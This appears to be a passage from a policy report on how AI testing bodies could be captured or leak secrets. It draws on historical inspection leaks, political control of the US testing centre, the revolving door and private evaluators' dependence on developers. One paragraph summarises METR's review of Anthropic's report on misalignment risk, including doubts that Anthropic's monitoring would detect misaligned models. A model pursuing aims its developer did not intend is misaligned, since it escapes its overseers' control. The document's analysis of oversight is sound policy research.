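### How colleagues exposed the leak

In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for the coming year. He also emailed her his résumé and wrote, "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG." In February he texted that he had "the grocery list", then gave her what she understood to be the final list, covering 47 audits. This could have done more harm than the 2016 leak because the audits were still under way. When Sweet asked what to do with the information, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use", according to the SEC order.

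Sweet then warned a partner that the PCAOB was going to inspect her audit. She told her supervisor that she suspected KPMG had obtained confidential information. Her report reached the firm's lawyers, and the firm told the PCAOB and began an investigation. Sweet burned some of the evidence on his backyard barbecue.

KPMG had been using the board's confidential information for about 21 months. The board had not discovered this itself, even though KPMG's inspection results had suddenly improved. Inspections are meant to improve results, so a regulator can't treat every improvement as suspicious.

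KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in June 2019. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) shows that the penalty covered both the leak and cheating on internal training exams, where some auditors had changed the pass mark and passed with less than 25% of answers correct. KPMG now locks its workpapers within two business days of a report. This would have made the 2016 alterations much harder, but it does not protect against a list that leaks while an audit is still in progress, as happened in 2017.

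KPMG also had a more respectable source of information, the PCAOB's own board members. Before KPMG's leaders met the full five-member board, they met privately with one or two of its members. Middendorf said that the members handed over draft agendas. One of them, Jay Hanson, recalled using his own draft once and denied breaking the ethics code. Nobody alleged a crime, but staff may take secrecy less seriously if their superiors give the industry previews.

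The two organisations also had many people in common. POGO found more than 340 PCAOB employees on LinkedIn who had worked for one of the four largest accounting firms, at a time when the board had a budget for 838 staff. At least 160 had moved the other way, and presumably most people in both groups leaked nothing.

### Whether an inspection plan is property

The criminal case eventually failed on a point of law. Prosecutors relied mainly on the federal wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to obtain "money or property" by deception. The trial judge accepted that the inspection lists could be property because the PCAOB had spent time and resources creating them. In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both remained free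 while they appealed.

In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), two officials had caused gridlock by changing the traffic lanes on a bridge to hurt a political rival. The Supreme Court held that controlling the lanes was an exercise of regulatory power, not a form of property. The federal appeals court in New York applied this reasoning in December 2022 in *United States v. Blaszczak*, where a government employee had leaked planned changes to health-insurance payment rates and hedge-fund analysts had traded on them. The court decided that the leaked plans weren't property.

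Prosecutors then abandoned the KPMG convictions. In a statement attached to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement* of July 2023, they conceded that the lists had value to the PCAOB only in exercising its regulatory power. The appeals court sent the case back for dismissal in December 2023 (Rollins, 2023, *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec*). Wada's lawyer said his client had committed no crime.

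Those who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions vacated. A judge vacated Britt's in January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets Wire Fraud Conspiracy Conviction Expunged* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that Holder's were vacated in March, after she had served eight months in prison, and that Sweet and Whittle had theirs vacated too.

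KPMG's $50 million penalty remained in force because it was based on a professional rule requiring auditors to act with integrity. Sweet's settlement with the SEC also remained in force. It barred him from practising before the agency as an accountant, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018).

The law may have moved back toward the prosecutors' original position. In *Kousisis v. United States*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a painting company and its manager, who had lied to win state construction contracts. The law professor Donna Nagy argues in *Supreme Court's Recent Interpretation of Wire Fraud* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this decision undermines *Blaszczak* in two ways. The Court held that wire fraud doesn't require the victim to lose money. It also read *Kelly* as applying only when interference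 with regulatory power is the aim of a scheme, not a side effect.

Nagy's argument applies better to the hedge-fund analysts than to KPMG. The analysts wanted trading profits and did not want to change the government's decision. KPMG wanted the lists so that its regulator would reach more favourable conclusions, which looks much more like an attempt to interfere with regulatory power. A prosecutor could answer that KPMG's immediate aim was to obtain the lists. But a developer that steals an AI test plan to pass the test would have the same defence as KPMG, while someone who steals the plan to trade the developer's shares might not.

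The appeals court in New York has also continued to read "property" narrowly. An employee of OpenSea, an online marketplace, traded on advance knowledge of which digital artworks it would feature. The court held that possible harm to the company's reputation wasn't enough to make that information property, according to Akin Gump's *Recent Developments in the Law of Federal Property Fraud*.

A current prosecution could test the question again. Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, allegedly made about $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid he had helped plan. His lawyers argue that government secrets don't count as property under the wire fraud law (Van Voris, 2026). Prosecutors reply that making money from embezzled information is ordinary insider trading (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026).

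At a hearing in October 2026, the judge appeared sceptical of the request to dismiss the case and kept the trial date of 7 December (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). *DOJ seeks to limit soldier's defense over Maduro raid bets* (Deese, 2026) reported on 1 December that prosecutors wanted to stop Van Dyke from arguing that such betting was common among soldiers. A conviction might not settle the property question, because the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* lists separate charges of misusing and stealing government information.

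For now, American prosecutors can't rely on the wire fraud law when someone leaks an inspection plan, especially in New York. Legislators could avoid the problem by making it a specific offence to leak AI test plans.

### A satellite manual sold for $3,000

William Kampiles worked at the CIA's operations centre for several months in 1977 and left after failing to get the work he wanted. He took a top-secret technical manual for the KH-11, a new spy satellite that sent its pictures to the ground electronically. In early 1978 he sold the manual to a Soviet official in Athens for $3,000. A jury convicted him of espionage that November, a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1979 in *United States v. Kampiles*.

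The manual mattered for arms control because the United States relied on satellites to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying limits on nuclear missiles. A CIA official testified at the trial that the manual described the satellite's capabilities and weaknesses, which would help the Soviet Union hide things from it.

The sale of the manual and its price are well established, but its effect on Soviet behaviour is not. By some accounts, Soviet officers hadn't realised that the KH-11 took photographs, so they left equipment uncovered when it passed overhead. If so, the manual gave them a reason to start hiding it. These accounts depend largely on intelligence sources, and it is hard to tell from a photograph whether a missing missile has been hidden.

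The CIA didn't notice that the manual was missing. Kampiles gave himself away by telling an acquaintance at the agency about his dealings with the Soviets, apparently hoping to be taken on as a double agent. He confessed to the FBI in August 1978, about six months after the sale. Evidence at his trial showed that more than a dozen other copies of the manual were also missing.

The United States couldn't redesign satellites already in orbit, and it went on using the KH-11 and its successors for decades.

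### Iraq and former agency staff

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. It recruits staff from its member states, including the countries it inspects, and most staff eventually return home.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1998 that Iraq had used its nationals' posts at the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn how inspections worked and what they missed. One of these Iraqis, he wrote, was an inspector. If his account is true, Iraq didn't need to steal documents or bribe anyone, because the agency had trained the people who helped to deceive it.

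Hamza is a doubtful witness, and a claim of this kind needs better support than his word. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, told UN officials in 1995 that Hamza was a liar, though Kamel had his own reasons to belittle him. Before the 2003 war, Hamza also wrongly warned that Iraq was close to having nuclear weapons.

Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency until after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that agency inspectors visited regularly. But Iraq may not have needed inside knowledge to do this. Under the agency's published rules, routine inspections concentrated on nuclear material that a country had declared. Anyone who read the rules could see that inspectors would rarely enter a building the country hadn't mentioned.

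If former staff gave away the weaknesses, the agency could have limited what each employee learned, but if the weaknesses were obvious from the rules, it needed better rules. It mostly changed the rules, and in 1997 it approved a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and more information. An AI enforcement body could waste effort guarding a method whose limits any competent developer can work out.

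### Iran and the agency's confidential documents

In a report on Iran dated 31 May 2025, the IAEA said that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, and warned that this could undermine inspections there. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told reporters in June that the agency had clearly established that Iran had done this and that the matter went back some years.

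*The Wall Street Journal* had described what may be the same affair in 2022. It reported that senior Iranian officials had circulated confidential agency documents between 2004 and 2006 and used them to prepare cover stories for questions they expected from inspectors. Its evidence came from an archive that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran in 2018. KPMG's partners had similarly used their first leaked list to prepare answers.

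Iran has rejected the accusations and says that the agency relies on forged material from Israel. The agency's statement is much stronger evidence than the archive because the agency can recognise its own documents, but it has not published them or said publicly how Iran obtained them. An employee may have passed them on, but Iran could also have hacked a computer or received them from another government. So although there is good evidence that an inspected country held its inspectors' secrets, there is only weak evidence that an insider leaked them.

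If the newspaper's dates are right, Iran had the documents for at least 12 years before the archive left Tehran. An agency that discovers a leak this late has to work out which of the answers it accepted in the meantime were rehearsed.

### American spying through UN inspections in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began searching Iraq for banned weapons in 1991. Its first head, Rolf Ekéus, said he had refused an Iraqi bribe. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded him in 1997. The commission had no intelligence service of its own, so it borrowed experts, aircraft and listening equipment from governments, especially the United States.

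Some of this help was part of the inspectors' job. Iraq was moving documents and equipment to keep them out of reach, so the commission listened to the radio messages of the Iraqi units it suspected of hiding them. But the same units protected Saddam, so anyone who understood their communications also learned a good deal about how to find him.

In January 1999 American officials told *The New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. That March *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden equipment in the commission's monitoring system and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for three years without the commission's knowledge.

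There is good evidence that the United States used the inspections to gather its own intelligence, though it comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. The purpose is disputed. The American government denied that it had used the commission to try to overthrow Saddam, and Butler denied that he had let the commission serve any country's private ends. Some analysts believe that the intelligence helped the United States and Britain choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. The targets included Saddam's security forces, which is consistent with that view, but the two governments had many other sources.

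The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq refused to let them return. A year later the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors had to be UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but said he would give none in exchange. Inspections resumed in November 2002, almost four years after they stopped.

The spying wasn't the only reason for the gap in inspections. Iraq had obstructed inspections and called the inspectors spies long before the newspaper reports, and the bombing alone might have ended its cooperation. But the disclosures showed that part of Iraq's accusation was true, which made it much harder for other governments to defend the commission, including those that had wanted inspections to continue.

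An AI enforcement body that borrows staff or equipment from an intelligence service could face the same problem. Even if the body did its own work honestly, foreign developers would have reason to doubt that their secrets would stay with the inspectors.

### Price, damage and time

| Case | What the source received | Time before discovery | Established | Alleged or disputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
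| KPMG | A job and higher pay, or the hope of a job | About 21 months | KPMG admitted the facts | Whether the leaks were a crime |
| Kampiles | $3,000 | About six months after the sale | The sale of the manual | How much the Soviet Union hid as a result |
| Iraq and the IAEA | No known payment | Unknown | Iraq hid a weapons programme | That former agency staff helped |
| Iran and the IAEA | Unknown | Possibly 12 years or more | The IAEA states that Iran had its documents | Who supplied them; Iran denies the charge |
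| UNSCOM | No known payment | About three years | American intelligence used the inspections | The purpose, and use in bombing |

Where we know what the leakers gained, it was small compared with the damage. Sweet's pay rise of $285,000 a year would have come to about $500,000 over the 21 months, a hundredth of the penalty KPMG later paid. Wada didn't get the job he wanted. The cost of the KH-11 programme is secret, but it must have been many thousands of times what Kampiles received.

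Leaks may be cheap to buy partly because they are harder to discover than corrupt decisions, since a leak leaves no strange verdict for a colleague to question. In the bribery model, the smallest bribe that works rises with the chance of discovery. An official with $300,000 to lose should want at least $300,000 to falsify a report if the chance of discovery is 50%, but only about $16,000 to leak information if the chance is 5%. These figures are invented, and they leave out motives such as Wada's anger about his promotion and Kampiles's wish to be a spy.

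The known cases probably understate how long leaks go unnoticed, since the longest-running ones may still be secret. They suggest that schedules and methods leak in different ways. Whittle told Sweet that Sweet was most valuable to KPMG on his first day, because his knowledge would become less relevant. KPMG needed a new list each year, so it had to find new sources and warn more partners, until one of them reported it. Kampiles needed only one meeting with the Soviets to hand over a manual that stayed useful for years. If he had kept quiet afterwards, the CIA might have taken much longer to find out.

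## What is known about capture and staff movement in today's AI bodies

There is no public case yet of a bribed evaluator or a sold test plan at a body that tests advanced AI. The public record covers who influences AI policy, who runs these bodies, and where their staff work before joining and after leaving. It can show where capture would be easy, but rarely whether anyone changed a finding.

### Studies of industry influence on AI policy

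*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but no one then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

They call a policy outcome capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it through an identifiable channel. An agency that fails for lack of money is not captured under this definition, and neither is one that listens to companies and then writes a good rule. The definition resembles Carpenter and Moss's test but doesn't explicitly require evidence of intent. The experts named four channels most often.

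| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials in meetings, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts and publicise helpful ones |

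Agenda-setting can be hard to recognise. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than officials and can produce more statistics. Testing bodies are exposed to agenda-setting from the start. If a developer supplies the first widely used test for biological risk, later evaluators may adopt the developer's standard for passing even if nobody lobbies them.

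Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the outcome Stigler emphasised. One thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Another said developers were not trying to hold back competitors because their own products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that has since weakened.

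Some of the experts didn't consider the revolving door a major issue yet. Others expected it to become one once governments began to enforce rules. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts were independent of the industry and had no wish to join it later.

The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how well it works. Wei and colleagues showed the interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. They also left bribes and private threats out of their discussion as less relevant to the United States, so the study is not evidence that these don't happen. In early 2024 nobody in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts were mostly describing pressure on people who write laws, not on people who test models.

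In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten instances involved prominent people moving between government and industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, two in the United States and two in Britain, an official owned a stake in a company while in office.

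These totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Of the 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared because it concerned regulation and industry influence, 24% described a revolving-door move and 40% described lobbying. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits, and 5% of them described a revolving-door move and 3% described lobbying.

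The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, and another pair might have settled them differently.

Some of the mechanisms are only loosely related to capture. Apart from public argument, the most common category was evading the law, such as by ignoring or stretching rules on copyright, privacy and competition. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily captured a regulator, and may end up in court. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. But they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than a count of news stories can support.

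To show that a developer had captured a testing body, a researcher would need the body's own files, such as drafts of a report from before and after a meeting with the developer. Neither study had such files.

### The American testing centre in 2026

CAISSI, then called CAISI, had three heads between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Transformer, the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

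The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department decided not to proceed with his appointment. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had actually started, but they agree that he was out quickly. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term, replaced him.

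In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) explains that the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

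A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

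Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. Quartz (2026) wrote that nobody gave a reason, and that Arvind Raman, who directs the centre's parent agency, NIST, became acting head.

The ban on publishing was partial. In late July the centre and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The administration had directed the centre in its own AI plan to research that subject and publish "as appropriate".

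In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running the centre when he told it to stop publishing, and the October plan formalised an arrangement that began around the time Burns left.

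The informal reporting to a White House office became public in November, when two unnamed former government officials described it to the Associated Press. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that critics worried the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The centre still had no permanent head.

### Capture, political control or neither

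Most of these events look more like political control than industry capture.

| Event | Signs of political control | Signs of industry capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal of Burns | The White House was in a dispute with his former employer | None known |
| Order to stop publishing | White House officials gave it | None known, and OpenAI had just asked for a stronger centre |
| Fall's resignation | No reason given | No reason given |
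| Move to the White House and informal reporting | Staff answer to the president's advisers | None yet, though companies may have more influence there |

Companies would probably have gained from some of the reports the centre stopped publishing. Budd's letter points out that the centre had compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American companies would want their customers to read these findings. An industry that controlled the centre might have stopped it from publishing on American models while encouraging it to publish more on Chinese ones.

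OpenAI's support for the centre is weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues note that many companies publicly favour AI regulation but are much less supportive in private. A company could also want a well-funded centre because it would rather face one federal tester than 50 state regulators.

Nobody has produced evidence that rival developers asked for the removal of a former Anthropic researcher, though they might have welcomed it. Removing him may even have made the centre look more independent of the industry. However, an evaluator there could reasonably conclude that a finding in favour of an unpopular company might end their career.

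Political control can make capture easier later. A company that wants to soften a finding at an independent agency has to persuade the technical staff or their managers. If the staff report to the White House, the company can go to a political adviser who has never seen the tests. This seems to have happened in some form after the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official pushed for friendlier terms for the industry. These officials may have been right about the models, but they had not tested them.

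Future decisions could help distinguish the two explanations. If political loyalty drives the centre's decisions, it should be harsher on developers that have quarrelled with the president and more lenient with his allies. If the industry as a whole has captured the centre, it should be more lenient with all American developers. Outsiders cannot check either prediction while the results stay secret.

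There is a respectable case for moving the centre closer to the president. It has had little influence where it is, and some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support, because Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart. But Leung's second job gives the institute access to the prime minister without putting its testers under a political office, and developers still publish its findings in their safety documents. A move to the White House would bring the centre similar influence, but its testers would lose independence if the president's advisers could also decide what they report.

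The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI receives between $80 million and $90 million. The two figures for the centre differ because Transformer counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, and the Associated Press apparently does not. Without a new source of money, the centre would lose a third of its budget when the loan runs out, so its managers have a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever can replace that money.

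### Who moves between companies and governments

Burns's career would have been normal for a senior technical post in this field. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, came from OpenAI via a research non-profit. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested. No public evidence suggests that Kelly favoured Anthropic while in office, and the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day. An investigator looking for favouritism would have to compare how the institute treated the two companies, as Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how patent examiners treated different law firms.

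More of the well-known American moves involve people above the centre. Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers, before joining the government in 2025. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of them, Scott Kupor, had been managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the same firm, was a White House AI adviser until the summer of 2026. He planned to keep advising from outside, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. A former official who keeps giving advice may have much the same influence as before, with fewer duties to disclose other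 interests.

Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who opposed regulation it considered misguided. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Kupor and Krishnan may well have held such views before they had any money at stake. If so, Carpenter and Moss would want more evidence before calling their influence regulatory capture.

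Moves from Congress to industry have also been common. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. One of Wei's interviewees pointed out that Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums, though the second seat may have had nothing to do with the aide.

In Britain, Leung and Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, both worked at OpenAI, and Irving also worked at Google DeepMind. The institute also hires from the intelligence services. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Someone with that background is less likely to be loyal to a developer, but foreign companies might worry about spying. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, moved from government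 to industry, becoming a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, about 15 months after leaving office.

The best-known European case is Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, who became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI developer. Two experts in Wei's study independently raised his case. He had been known as a critic of the technology industry, but then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some of the EU AI Act's requirements. He was a national politician who had already left office, so his case is better evidence about how companies influence legislation than about the AI Office. No comparable move from the Office's evaluation unit is widely known, which is unsurprising because the Office has had enforcement powers for only a few months.

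### Pay

Pay gives staff a strong incentive to leave government for AI developers. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, while in 2025 Anthropic advertised many research jobs at $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. An evaluator at the top of the federal scale who moved to such a job would earn roughly $600,000 to $1.8 million more over five years. UK AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what developers pay. Basic pay for a contract specialist at the European Commission starts at roughly €4,000 a month.

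These pay gaps undermine the argument that good pay keeps inspectors honest. In the model that Becker and Stigler inspired, officials behave because dismissal would mean a worse-paid job. AI evaluators could earn more working for developers, so dismissal is a financial threat only if a scandal would also keep developers from hiring them. Their honesty therefore has to depend mostly on fear of prosecution and a damaged reputation, and on the sense of purpose that led them to accept a lower salary.

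Raising public salaries would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because no government could match what a developer can offer in shares. Paying 36 evaluators $200,000 more each would cost an extra $7.2 million a year, nearly half of the American centre's budget. That might still be good value if it kept experienced people from leaving after 18 months.

### Officials who own shares in AI companies

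An official who owns part of a company gains when it does well, even without changing jobs. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their financial interests, but the government can waive the ban if it considers the interest too small to matter.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received such waivers. According to the waivers, he and his firm had sold, or were selling, most of the holdings that could cause a conflict. That November, *The New York Times* counted 708 remaining technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules.

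The number of Sacks's investments is a poor guide to how much he stood to gain, because nearly every software company now has some connection to AI, and hundreds of small stakes may be worth less than one large one. The waivers made it legal for him to work on AI policy, but they didn't remove whatever interest remained. As with the revolving door, nobody can tell from his advice whether the investments affected it, because he had publicly opposed strict AI regulation anyway.

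Sacks did not run the testing centre, but Transformer lists him, by then a former official, among the people the president listened to when the government decided whether to block Mythos and Fable. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks had left to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and that Ryan Baasch, a White House official, was continuing his work. Trump has since asked that council for a report on AI's risks. A rule limited to the testers' own investments would not have covered any of this.

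In 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI companies, including Anthropic, became chair of the taskforce that later became UK AISI. The British government announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models the taskforce would examine. Selling the shares removed his direct financial interest in those companies, but he presumably still knew and liked many of the founders.

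### Why AI bodies hire from AI companies

A ban on hiring from developers would remove some of these conflicts, but it might also leave a testing body unable to do its job, because much of the knowledge about how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities exists only inside a few companies. Transformer describes the American centre's staff as among the strongest technical experts in Washington and names Christiano as an example.

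An evaluator who has never worked at a developer may also be easier to mislead. If a company says a worrying result came from a faulty test, a former employee of a similar company is more likely to know whether that is plausible. Similarly, state bank examiners were more lenient where they had less experience, and Japan's nuclear regulators sometimes lacked the expertise to challenge the utilities. People who left a developer because they disagreed with its approach to safety may even be tougher on it than outsiders would be.

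Technical expertise doesn't determine which policies staff will favor, though. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that adding technical staff, whom companies sometimes pay for, made congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may have prevented bad laws, or they may have brought the industry's assumptions with them. Nobody suggested to Wei and colleagues that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak thought financial regulators had with banks. That is mildly reassuring, but the American institute was only a few months old at the time, and few evaluators had been in their jobs long enough to identify with the industry.

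An AI body can reduce the risk and keep the expertise by not assigning staff to work that involves their former employers. A former OpenAI employee could test Google's models, for example. With five developers this is possible but awkward, because an evaluator might favour a former employer by being too hard on its competitor. A body could also recruit from universities and the security industry, although many academics depend on developers for funding and computing power.

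### Who pays private evaluators and who lets them in

Governments and the public also rely on private evaluators, which depend on developers for access to models and sometimes for income. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and free computing power. Other evaluators are ordinary businesses. The clients of Irregular, a security-testing company, include OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 Irregular raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI.

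Refusing payment removes only part of a private evaluator's dependence on developers. The evaluator has no legal right to see an unreleased model, so the developer decides which version it gets, for how long, and how much it learns about the model's training. A developer that dislikes the result can refuse access next time. Losing access could hurt an evaluator as much as losing a paying client if its reputation depends on testing the newest models.

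Developers may also control what an evaluator publishes. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, it received confidential information from OpenAI, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this and said it was not true of its other reports. Without that disclosure, readers could not have known that OpenAI had approved the text.

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently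 ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review is good evidence that an evaluator with no legal powers can criticise a company it depends on for access, at least when the company tolerates the criticism. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have agreed with the conclusion and praised the safeguards instead.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because the examples remain secret, readers have to trust METR's judgment of them, and a less honest evaluator could have reported the opposite with little risk of being contradicted.

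One review can't show how evaluators usually behave, partly because developers choose whether to invite an evaluator. Suppose four out of ten developers would get a harsh review. If two of those four refuse to take part and the other six developers all agree, only two of the eight published reviews (25%) would be harsh, rather than 40%. The public would then get too favourable a picture of the industry even if every evaluator were honest.

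Private and public evaluators also know one another. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that Christiano founded, and METR's founder used to work at OpenAI. If the American centre asked METR to check one of its evaluations, the two might agree because they had learned the same methods from the same people. An evaluator from a different background, such as aviation safety or hacking, might be less skilled at testing models but more likely to notice a mistake that both had made.

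### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose giving private evaluators a formal role as licensed regulators. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and the regulators would compete for developers' business. Supporters argue that competition would make regulators better at their jobs and harder to capture, because a company would have to corrupt a firm that had other clients and a licence to lose.

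A private regulator's financial incentive to resist pressure from a client depends on how many clients it has. Suppose a regulator has five clients that each pay it $2 million a year, and one threatens to leave unless it gets a lenient report. If the regulator refuses, it keeps $8 million a year. If it gives in, it keeps $10 million unless the government finds out and revokes its licence. Refusing earns more on average if the chance of discovery is above 20%. A regulator with only one client would lose all its income by refusing, so giving in would earn it more unless discovery were certain. With about five leading American developers and several competing regulators, some regulators would probably have only one or two large clients.

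Having many clients hasn't always kept auditors independent. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. The firm as a whole had good reason to risk losing Enron to protect its reputation. But Enron was an enormous client for the Houston partners who handled its accounts, so they had more to lose from offending it. A private AI regulator's interests could differ in the same way from those of the person who signs its report.

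The main worry about competition is that developers will shop for leniency. Suppose each regulator would independently fail a borderline model with probability 0.7. A developer assigned to one regulator has a 30% chance of passing. If it can sound out five and hire the one that seems most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass the model rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). This can happen even if everyone acts honestly, because the developer only has to find the most lenient regulator. New York's vehicle-testing garages and Gujarat's pollution auditors were under the same pressure.

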